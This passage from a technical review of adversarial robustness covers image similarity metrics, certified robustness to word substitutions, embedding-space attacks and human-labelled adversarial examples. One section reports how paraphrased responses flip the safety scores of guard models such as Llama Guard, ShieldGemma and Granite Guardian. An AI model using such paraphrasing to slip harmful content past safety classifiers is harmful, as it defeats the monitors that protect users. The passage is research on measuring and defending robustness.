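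### Shifts and crops

LPIPS compares the network's activations for two images position by position, so a crop misaligns them much as it misaligns pixels. The effect is usually smaller because each position in a later layer covers a large area of the image, so a slight shift may leave its activations nearly the same.

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, first tested how well people notice such movements. They cut pairs of 256 × 256 pixel crops from photographs, with one crop shifted by up to nine pixels, and showed each pair side by side. The 30 people whose answers they kept knew there might be a shift. These participants called the crops the same 80.7% of the time when the shift was one pixel, 56.0% at two, 26.7% at five and 10.0% at nine. A perfect measure of what people notice would therefore count many nine-pixel shifts as different, even though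 most of them do not affect the correct label.

They then shifted both distorted images in each BAPPS case, but not the original, and counted how often this reversed the ranking.

| Measure | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 3.6% | 7.6% | 10.8% |
| SSIM | 3.2% | 7.2% | 13.7% |
| LPIPS | 2.8% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The shift-tolerant version changes the network's design, for example by blurring activations before discarding positions. Its judgments matched people's about as often as those of an ordinary LPIPS network trained the same way. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) introduced PIM, a measure that achieved similar tolerance by learning from neighbouring video frames, in which objects have often moved slightly. PIM's score for predicting which differences people notice fell by less than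 one point when 64-pixel patches were shifted by two pixels. The score for LPIPS fell by about three or seven points, depending on the version.

These tests do not show that a shifted image stays inside a perturbation set. Suppose the two distorted images are at distances 0.2 and 0.3 from the original, and the shift raises these distances to 0.6 and 0.7. The ranking is the same, but a perturbation set with a distance limit of 0.5 now excludes both images.

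DreamSim should cope better with misalignment because it compares one embedding for each whole image. Its training dataset, NIGHTS, also differs from BAPPS. According to *DiffSim* (2024), NIGHTS contains 20,019 sets of three computer-generated pictures, each with a reference and two variations that differ in ways such as pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects, not just in blur or noise. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared DreamSim with LPIPS and DISTS on crops of textures, and DreamSim most consistently gave a smaller distance to two crops of real textures than to a real crop paired with a computer-generated imitation.

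A texture has no single object that a crop could remove, so this is an easier test than cropping a photograph of a bird. DreamSim may also have an advantage on such photographs. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) notes that DreamSim penalises damage to prominent objects more than damage to the background. This would help it distinguish a crop that removes a wall from one that removes the bird, but it would be the wrong priority for a classifier that has to recognise something in the background.

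### Recent comparisons with human judgement

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) compared how often older measures made the same choice as people with how often general-purpose models that accept both images and text did.

| Test | LPIPS | DreamSim | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the odd one out | 46.2% | 50.5% | 57.6% | 62.0% |
| Edited images | 62.2% | 63.7% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
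| Composite images | 69.4% | 67.0% | 78.6% | 74.6% |
| New views of a scene | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| 3D models made from images | 65.9% | 75.8% | 78.5% | 74.4% |

The general-purpose models did best overall. DreamSim beat LPIPS on three of the five tests, by about ten percentage points on 3D models, and did slightly worse on the other two. The result for new views of a scene is surprising, because *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* reports that small changes of camera angle often make SSIM and LPIPS scores differ from human judgments. The results evidently depend a great deal on which pairs of images are compared.

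The study's own measure takes a text prompt as well as images. It scored 65.0% on the odd-one-out test after training on data of the same kind. No single distance suits every task, and a prompt can address this problem. *CLPIPS* (2026) instead retrains LPIPS on people's rankings for one task, because existing measures still do not reproduce judgements specific to a task or a person.

Matching human judgments on such tests is not enough for a measure to define a perturbation set, because the test images weren't chosen to exploit the measure's mistakes. DreamSim matches human judgments on 96.2% of the NIGHTS cases, but on only 0.5% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 4/255.

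## Defining similarity in text by word lists, embeddings and paraphrases

For text, as for images, we can list the allowed changes or measure distance with a neural network. We can also use one language model to paraphrase a text and another to check that the paraphrases keep its meaning.

### Substitution lists

The simplest perturbation set for text gives each word a fixed list of substitutes and contains every sentence we can form by keeping each word or replacing it with one from its list. The set grows quickly with sentence length. If a sentence has ten words with eight substitutes each, there are nine choices at each position and 9¹⁰ sentences, or about 3.5 billion.

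In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word. The median IMDB film review had 10³¹ allowed versions. They adapted their lists from GeneticAttack, which takes a word's nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space and drops those that make the text much less likely under a language model. But they fixed the lists in advance for the original text and allowed only one replacement per position, which stops the text from drifting in meaning through a chain of near-synonyms.

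They also considered making the classifier treat all neighbouring words as the same word, which would by itself guarantee robustness. But the chains of neighbours were so long that 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", would have merged into one.

### Checking every sentence at once

No program can test 10³¹ reviews one by one, so Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on the classifier's score that hold for every allowed sentence. Suppose a classifier represents each word by two numbers, a and b.

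| Word | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| excellent | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| terrific | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| movie | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The classifier adds up the a values and the b values of all the words, computes the score 2a − b, and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. For "great film", the totals are 1.0 and 0.5, so the score is 1.5. Now let the first word be "great", "excellent" or "terrific", and the second "film" or "movie":

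1. The first word's a lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and its b between 0.2 and 0.5. For the second word, the ranges are 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3.
2. Adding these ranges puts the total a between 0.7 and 1.1 and the total b between 0.3 and 0.8.
3. The score is lowest when a is as small and b as large as possible, which gives 2 × 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6.

Since 0.6 is above zero, all six sentences get the answer "positive". An extra word adds only one pair of ranges to this calculation, although it multiplies the number of sentences.

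The true minimum is 0.8, for "terrific film". The calculated limit is lower because it combines the a of "terrific" with the b of "excellent", and no word on the list has both. In a network with several layers, the program calculates each layer's ranges from those of the layer before, so the gap between the calculated limit and the true minimum grows. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the calculated worst-case loss low as well as to label the original reviews correctly. The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

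| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Added reviews with random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Low calculated worst case | 75.0% | 74.2% |

True robust accuracy lies between the two columns, so for the last network we know it to within a percentage point. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. The drawback was a drop in accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

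The method worked for networks with few layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method could not certify BERT at all, because the ranges widen exponentially with depth. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

Such a certificate guarantees the same answer for every sentence the lists allow, even if the substitutions change which answer is right. Few neighbours in an embedding space are true synonyms, and replacements that are harmless one at a time can together change the meaning. In one attack on the ordinary network that changed 15 words of a review, "The creature looked very cheesy" became "The creature seemed supremely dorky". The lists also exclude any rewording that adds, removes or reorders words.

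### Smoothing for large language models

Randomised smoothing needs only a model's answers, whereas interval methods need access to its weights, which companies often keep private. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, an older model. The method first shortens each text to the words that a language model ranks as most important. It then makes 1,000 copies, each of which keeps a random selection of those words and replaces the others with similar ones, mostly from WordNet. It discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted, has ChatGPT-3.5 label the rest, and returns the most frequent label.

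Suppose the text has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and an attacker changes d. The share of copies that keep at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For n = 10, s = 3 and d = 1, Δ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Suppose there are two possible labels and the winning one has probability 0.75. If all the affected copies had voted for it and then switched, its probability would fall to 0.45 and it would lose. Wang and colleagues assume instead that the winning label was as common among the affected copies as among all copies. At most 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 of the votes can then switch, which leaves 0.525, so the method certifies one changed word.

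This assumption can fail when the label depends on one word. Copies of "I can hardly recommend it" that keep "hardly" are more likely to be labelled negative than copies that don't. The proof also requires that the original and attacked texts give the same copies when every changed word is removed. But the method replaces each removed word with a similar word, so the attacker's change can still affect the replacement. The certified figures are therefore better read as estimates than as strict guarantees.

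On average, the method certified robustness to 1.58 changed words for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. The replacements can be any words, not just synonyms, so the certified set is an L0 ball. For a mathematics problem, this set includes versions that change "three apples" to "five apples". A model that kept its answer after that change would usually be wrong.

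### Balls in embedding space

A language model first turns each word into a vector. Vectors, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, so projected gradient descent works on embeddings much as it does on pixels. One backward pass through the network gives a direction of change for all the word vectors at once, whereas a substitution attack has to try many candidates. Jia and colleagues ruled out adversarial training on real substitutions because a search at every training step would have been too slow. Many methods therefore train on changed input embeddings, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* This approach is often called continuous adversarial training, while latent adversarial training changes the activations of a later layer.

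However, most points in such a ball don't correspond to any text. In the five-word example, "excellent" and "terrific" are both at an L2 distance of √0.1 ≈ 0.32 from "great". A ball of radius 0.2 around "great" contains no other word, so no sentence can produce any of the altered vectors in it. A ball of radius 0.35 contains both synonyms, along with infinitely many points that match no word. With real embeddings, a ball large enough to include synonyms may also include antonyms. Activations in later layers depend on the whole text, so it is even harder to tell which ones a real sentence could produce. Training of this kind may still make a model more robust to real rewordings, but only tests on real text can show whether it does.

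We can also limit the distance between embeddings of whole texts instead of moving the vector of each word. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) did this for spam filters in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*. When they reworded "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it" as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it", the cosine similarity to the original was 0.992. A string of random letters scored 0.735. The random letters fooled their filter more thoroughly than the rewording did, so an attacker model without restrictions would select them, even though a spammer would gain nothing by sending them.

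Benfield and colleagues suggest requiring similarity above a threshold such as 0.9. This excludes the random letters, but nonsense scores so high that there is little room to set a threshold above it. The sentence filters in substitution attacks have the same problem. The simulated spammer also changes the email's embedding directly, so the result may not be the embedding of any email.

Similarity scores for whole texts can also miss a small but important change. Li and colleagues point out that two summaries can be similar overall and still differ in a medical condition, a number or the final conclusion. They split each version into segments, match the segments across the two versions, and penalise the pairs that differ most.

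### Neighbourhoods defined by a second model

An attacker often uses one embedding model, the proxy, to check that a paraphrase is similar to the original, and attacks a different model, the target. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, calculate how far the target's embedding can move while the proxy's moves by at most η. They approximate small rewordings by a continuous step u. The squared movement is then about uᵀAu for the target and uᵀBu for the proxy, where the matrices A and B describe how sensitive each model is to rewordings in each direction. The largest squared movement of the target is η²λ, where λ is the largest possible value of

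uᵀAu / uᵀBu

Suppose rewordings can go in two directions. A unit step in the first direction moves the target by 2 and the proxy by 1, while a unit step in the second moves the target by 1 and the proxy by 0.2. If the proxy can move by at most η = 0.1, the attacker can take 0.1 of a step in the first direction, which moves the target by 0.2, or half a step in the second, which moves it by 0.5. The second direction is better for the attacker because it barely moves the proxy. Here λ = (1/0.2)² = 25. The label can change if moving the target by 0.5 in that direction crosses the border between labels.

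If some change moves the target but not the proxy, there is no limit on how far the target can move. If the proxy and the target are the same model, λ is 1 in every direction, so the target never moves farther than η. This makes the model's own embedding a poor tool for finding its mistakes, but it does not make the model safe.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do not claim that real paraphrases form a continuous space. If a search through actual sentences finds one that changes the label, the model is not robust in that neighbourhood, but a failed search does little to prove robustness unless the candidates cover the neighbourhood densely. Conversely, the formula may identify a change that no sentence can produce.

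### Paraphrases written and judged by models

Paraphrases written by a language model are real text and can change a whole sentence at once, but a test must reject those that change the meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used this approach on guard models, which score how safe another model's response is from 0 to 1. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to paraphrase responses based on ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and then to judge whether each paraphrase had the same meaning as the original.

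They validated the judge on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting a rating of at least 4 as the same meaning. Only 64% of the pairs that the judge accepted met this standard, and it accepted 57% of all the pairs that met it. Requiring the judge to be at least 98% confident raised the first figure to 92% but lowered the second to 6.5%. The paper treats this stricter filter as optional.

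The 64% comes from a test in which most pairs had different meanings. Most attempts at paraphrase are probably faithful, so the figure does not mean that a third of the paraphrases in the study were wrong. The judge wrongly accepted 108 of the 1,041 test pairs with different meanings, or about 10%. If 90% of the paraphrases were faithful and the judge performed as it did in the test, about 98% of those it accepted would be faithful. But a faulty paraphrase is probably harder to recognise than a pair of unrelated sentences, especially for the model that wrote it.

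Pinneri and Louizos counted how often at least one paraphrase moved a response's score across 0.5, the threshold between "unsafe" and "safe". The table groups the responses by their original score.

| Guard model | Score up to 0.25 | In between | Score of 0.75 or more | Average of the three | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% | 44.5% | 24.7% |
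| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% | 29.8% | 15.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% | 35.0% | 6.5% |

Responses that a model confidently rated safe almost never changed label, but those it confidently rated unsafe often did. The average gives each group equal weight, regardless of size. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that the unsafe group was small, so the average probably overstates how often a typical response changes label.

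A smaller test avoids the problem of the judge by using paraphrases that people wrote and checked. The sentences were all refusals, such as "That request goes beyond what I'm allowed to assist with". The larger Llama Guard gave them average safety scores above 0.95, but after some prompts a refusal's score differed from the standard refusal's by more than 0.9. Guard models therefore have some instability that a faulty judge cannot explain.

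Pinneri and Louizos trained the models with the same target score for all paraphrases of a response. Using the mean score as the target reduced label changes, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate safety test fell. They therefore set the target below the mean when a few paraphrases scored much higher than the rest, and above it when a few scored much lower. The last column of the table shows the results with this adjusted target. Accuracy on the safety test rose by one to three percentage points for five of the six models and hardly changed for the sixth.

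The improvement did not fully extend to paraphrases in unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. On these, label changes among confidently safe responses became more common for three of the six models. For the larger Granite Guardian, the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

If a judge accepts a paraphrase with a different meaning, a model that rightly changes its answer appears fragile. One of the paraphrase pairs in the guard-model study is "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access". The second sentence lets authorised people in, so a guard model may be right to score the two differently. The larger Llama Guard scored them 0.21 and 0.90 before training and 0.12 and 0.44 afterwards, so the training reduced a difference that may have been justified.

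Weaknesses shared by the judge and the model under test tend to make the model look more robust than it is. If both miss the same change of meaning, the model keeps its old answer and passes, so the test counts an invariance adversarial example as a success. The judge may also reject valid paraphrases because their wording is unfamiliar, and these may be the ones that a similar model would get wrong.

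Using a different model as the judge helps, but a search for difficult paraphrases can still exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite factual questions, rewarding it when the judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted the new question as equivalent and another model then answered it incorrectly. A rewrite that subtly changes the question can meet both conditions. The table gives results on TruthfulQA, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly before the rewrite.

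| Model answering | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 14.6% |

Yu and colleagues checked the judge, DeepSeek-V3, against two other language models and against people. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of single paraphrases, the other two models accepted 83.7% and 85.8%, and people accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. These overall rates don't show whether the judges accepted the same paraphrases, but they do limit how many failures the judge's mistakes could explain. People rejected about 17% of paraphrases. Even if the judge had accepted all of those and every one had caused a "wrong" answer, most of the failures of the first three models would remain. For GPT-5, faulty paraphrases could in principle account for all the failures after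 a single paraphrase.

Training on such paraphrases improved consistency more than knowledge. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and tested it on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. The share of questions it answered correctly in every paraphrased form rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one form fell from 38.3% to 35.4%.

### Testing for stability and change

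A model that gives every text the same label passes any test based only on paraphrases. A two-sided test also includes edits that change the meaning, and requires the answer to change with them. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, built such a test from synonyms and antonyms. They used two tasks, MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and QQP, in which it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. An attack could replace any number of words with synonyms, or one word with an antonym. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against BERT, so lower figures are better.

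| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, synonyms only | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER, a certified training method, gave the best protection against synonym substitution but made BERT more likely to ignore antonyms. In one pair, both questions were about the difference between analog and digital systems. When "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them, a standard BERT model still classified the questions as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

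Ordinary adversarial training reduced both kinds of error on QQP, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Part of the trade-off may come from the word lists. Chen and colleagues took synonyms from the neighbours of each word in GloVe, an ordinary word embedding that can place antonyms close together. Training on these lists could teach a model to ignore some antonym substitutions.

Balanced adversarial training adds a penalty based on distances in the model's own embedding space. If x is the original text, x₁ a version with synonyms and x₂ a version with an antonym, the penalty is

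max(0, d(x, x₁) + m − d(x, x₂))

The penalty disappears only when the antonym version is farther away than the synonym version by at least a margin m. With m = 1, a synonym distance of 0.3 and an antonym distance of 0.4, the penalty is 0.9. This is the alignment condition of Tramèr and colleagues with a margin added, applied to particular pairs of edits instead of all possible inputs. Training with this penalty improved both results compared with ordinary training, but protected against synonyms less well than SAFER did.

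The test assumes that replacing a word with its antonym changes the correct label, which is not always true. If a text says "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", replacing "great" with "bad" doesn't affect whether it implies that people should do something outdoors. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out types of example where an antonym rarely changes the label, such as pairs of questions that already had different meanings.

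Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, tested models that score how well a caption fits an image. The test used 40,000 photographs, each with five captions written by people, and changed the captions while keeping the images fixed. Paraphrasing a caption, such as by adding "a photo of" to the start, should leave the score almost the same. Replacing an object, colour or number with a different one should lower it.

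| Model | Average change in score after a paraphrase | Original caption scored above the false one |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 89.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 90.8% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 64.9% |
| SigLIP base, 384-pixel input | 0.058 | 46.4% |

In a test of paraphrases alone, the large SigLIP model would look almost as good as OpenCLIP, but it preferred the original caption hardly more often than chance. Lee attributes SigLIP's poor results to its training, which scores each pair of image and caption separately instead of ranking captions against one another. This may not be the whole explanation, because SigLIP is good at classifying images by comparing them with captions that name different objects, which requires telling a true object name from a false one. The test may therefore have prepared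 text incorrectly for the SigLIP models.

Even the better models' accuracy varied with the kind of error in the false caption. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored the original caption higher in 95.5% of cases when the false one named a different object, 82.7% when it gave a different colour, and only 66.5% when it gave a different number. When Lee paraphrased the caption before making it false, the model's overall rate fell from 86.6% to 74.7%.

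## Letting people decide which inputs count

Word lists, embeddings and language-model judges are substitutes for human readers, and an attack can exploit cases where their judgments differ from people's. Asking people directly avoids this problem. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that people can label clearly but the model mislabels. The definition doesn't require a starting input or a distance measure, so even an unaltered photograph of a cat counts if the model labels it a dog.

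### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest based on this definition. Defenders would publish a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers could submit any image. A classifier would lose as soon as it called an unambiguous bird a bicycle, or the reverse. Half of the prize money would go to the defenders whose classifier was the first to last 90 days without such a mistake, and the other half to attackers.

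At least three people would check each submitted image. It would count as unambiguous only if all of them agreed on the following points:

- The image definitely contains one of the two objects and definitely does not contain the other. Raters were to answer "definitely" only if they were confident that no other rater would disagree.
- The largest bird or bicycle fills at least half of the image.
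- The whole object is visible, with nothing in front of it and no part outside the frame.
- The object is real or a photorealistic rendering, not a drawing, toy or sculpture.

These rules make the labels very reliable, but they also exclude many clear pictures. A picture of a bicycle with part of a wheel cropped off would not count, although nobody would mistake it for a bird. A classifier could therefore win the contest and still fail on crops that cut into the object.

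Brown and colleagues let a classifier abstain on every image that attackers submitted. To stop it from abstaining on everything, they required it to answer for at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, and to get all of those answers right. A classifier that recognised ordinary photographs and abstained on anything unusual would meet this requirement. Such a classifier would be useful where a person can take over, but robust accuracy is a stricter standard because it counts only correct answers.

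The contest was to begin after a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The table shows results from the contest's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. Each classifier could abstain on 20% of the images.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | Rotations and shifts | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
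| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence that a defence can withstand unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a trivial defence could stop both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the image and rounding the classifier's outputs to 0 or 1. This only hides the information those attacks rely on.

The full contest apparently never started. In April 2020, the organisers were still checking the winning entry and preparing for the launch, according to a copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms. A December 2025 directory entry, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the last change to the contest's code as September 2020.

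### The cost of human labels

Without a distance measure, every test needs human labels. For *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), three people labelled each of 5,400 attacked images, for a total of 16,200 labels. When an attack tries hundreds of versions of each image, people cannot label every version, so they label only the images the search finds. Some of those images will be invalid.

Human labels also cannot yield a certificate, because a proof has to cover a set that a program can describe, and no formula describes the set of all images that people would call a bird. If a classifier survives 90 days of attacks, we know only that nobody who tried found a mistake.

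### Testing whether altered images pass as real

Many later papers use "unrestricted" more narrowly, for changes to an existing image that have no norm limit but are still meant to go unnoticed. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines such an example as an altered image for which people's most common label stays the same, the model's answer is wrong, and people rate the image about as real as unaltered ones. The paper attributes similar conditions to Brown and colleagues, but their contest did not require an original image or an unnoticed change.

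SCOOTER is a procedure for testing the third condition. It recruits raters through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and uses the site's filters to select people who report fluent English and normal colour vision. Raters then have to pass several checks:

1. They read the digits in five colour-blindness test images, without a single mistake.
2. They pick the edited picture from each of six pairs and get at least five right.
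3. They rate 106 images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are real, fifty come from the attack, and six are attention checks, such as a heavily corrupted picture or one with a written instruction. Anyone who fails two of the six is excluded.

Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 people to test six attacks and kept the answers of 346. More than 100 failed a colour test, although all had reported normal colour vision. Some of them were probably just inattentive.

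SCOOTER uses an equivalence test, which has to show that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by less than 0.2. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because a study with too few raters may find no difference even if one exists. The 0.2 margin is based on how much the average rating of real images varied between simulated groups of 50 raters.

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the measured difference is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.04. The difference is 2.5 standard errors below the margin, so the attack passes the equivalence test, which requires about 1.65 at the 5% level. The same difference would also be significant in an ordinary test. If the standard error were 0.1, the difference would not be significant in an ordinary test, but the attack would still fail the equivalence test because the true difference could easily exceed 0.2.

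All six attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The first three in the table change colours, and the others use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Average rating, altered images | Average rating, real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
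| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the attacks passed. Even AdvPP was far from meeting the margin, and it rarely fooled the classifier. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier may force attacks to make more obvious changes. Their raters were also looking for signs of editing, which people who see an image by chance usually don't do.

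The ratings don't measure whether the images kept their labels. People would notice an unnatural red tint on a lizard, but the image still shows a lizard, so a classifier that calls it something else is wrong. Most of these images could therefore be valid unrestricted adversarial examples in Brown and colleagues' sense, but only a labelling study could confirm it.

Cheaper substitutes for human raters did poorly on the cases that matter most. A SCOOTER study costs about £215, while having GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rate all the images from one attack would cost at most about $5. GPT-4o rated 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks as modified, but only 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP, which people also found hardest to spot. A ranking that combined several automatic measures of image quality put NCF first, although people found its changes the most obvious.

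### Where robust classifiers and people disagree

Reznik and colleagues used human labels to ask whether classifiers that are robust within a norm ball also agree with people elsewhere. To make each of the 1,008 pictures mentioned earlier, they chose two of their four robust ImageNet classifiers and two categories, A and B. They then adjusted the input to the image generator, BigGAN, until the first classifier was confident in A and the second in B. The search maximised

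log f₁(A | x) + log f₂(B | x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign. If both are 0.9, the score is −0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is −2.31, so a high score requires both classifiers to be confident.

The eight categories, which include lion, golden retriever and race car, form 56 ordered pairs. Each category pair has three images for each of the six pairs of classifiers, which makes 1,008 images in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images, with ten people judging each image. They chose A or B and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

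| Classifier | Robust accuracy, L∞ 4/255 | Agreement with individual choices |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

The last column covers only images made to make that classifier disagree with another. On the same images, a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not just guessing.

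The design forced the four classifiers' agreement figures to average 50%, but individual figures could have been far from that. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier scored about 86%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. With real people, none of the four was clearly closer to human choices than the others, even though their robust accuracy differs by up to 20 percentage points. The same was true for images on which all ten people chose the same answer, where the classifiers' agreement with people ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%.

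Images made with other classifiers give a better estimate of how often a robust classifier agrees with people. On these images, the four classifiers agreed with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. The seventeen other robust classifiers ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, with an average of 67.3%, so even the best of them fell short of the 81.3% agreement between people. Among the seventeen, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

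These results are consistent with the classifiers' robust accuracy. Adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only in small balls around training photographs, and the generated images did not have to lie in any of them. Outside the balls, the training does not directly determine the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever". A high position in a norm-ball ranking is therefore no evidence that a classifier labels other images as people would.

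It is unclear how often this matters for ordinary photographs, because the images came from a generator and were chosen so that classifiers would disagree on them. People also had to pick one of two labels even if they would have called an image neither, so an image on which all ten people agreed would not necessarily pass the contest's test for an unambiguous picture. All the classifiers were built for the same threat model, L∞ changes of up to 4/255, and Reznik and colleagues note that other kinds of robustness might give different results. They tested no ordinary classifiers, so the study does not show whether adversarial training improves or harms agreement with people.

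### The range of images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues found evidence that robustness does bring networks closer to people in one respect. They measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class by the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the number of values in an image, and each λ is the variance of the accepted images in one of D perpendicular directions. If the variances in three directions are 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is 2²/2 = 2. If they are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is lower, at 1.44/1.02 ≈ 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

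A set that extends in more directions tends to come closer to any given image. The squared difference between two random points in the unit cube averages 1/6 per coordinate. If a set extends far in d of the D directions, only the other D − d separate a random point from it, and they contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. For CIFAR-10, where D = 3,072, this is about 510 when d is 10, but only 2 when d is 3,060. With d that large, a small change should move almost any image into the wrong class.

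In their comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell from about 3,060 for an ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, which is still far above the 10 or so for real photographs. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. People could recognise only a few of the accepted images that the researchers generated, and these came from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. One of these networks produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses, and its dimensions for those classes were between 80 and 140.

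The correlation may partly result from starting each search from noise and stopping as soon as the network was confident enough. If a network is easy to fool, the search barely changes the noise, so the results vary in almost every direction. A robust network needs larger changes, which are more likely to give the results something in common. The study therefore doesn't establish that a high dimension causes adversarial examples, or that lowering it would remove them.

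The two studies do not conflict. Salvatore and colleagues compared networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%, while the seventeen classifiers in the other study ranged only from 39% to 61%, so a weak trend among them would be hard to detect. The studies also measured different things, since dimension describes how varied the accepted images are, not which images they are. Two networks could accept equally narrow sets of "lion" images, yet only one might classify a particular picture as a lion. Salvatore and colleagues found that even in robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

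### When people disagree

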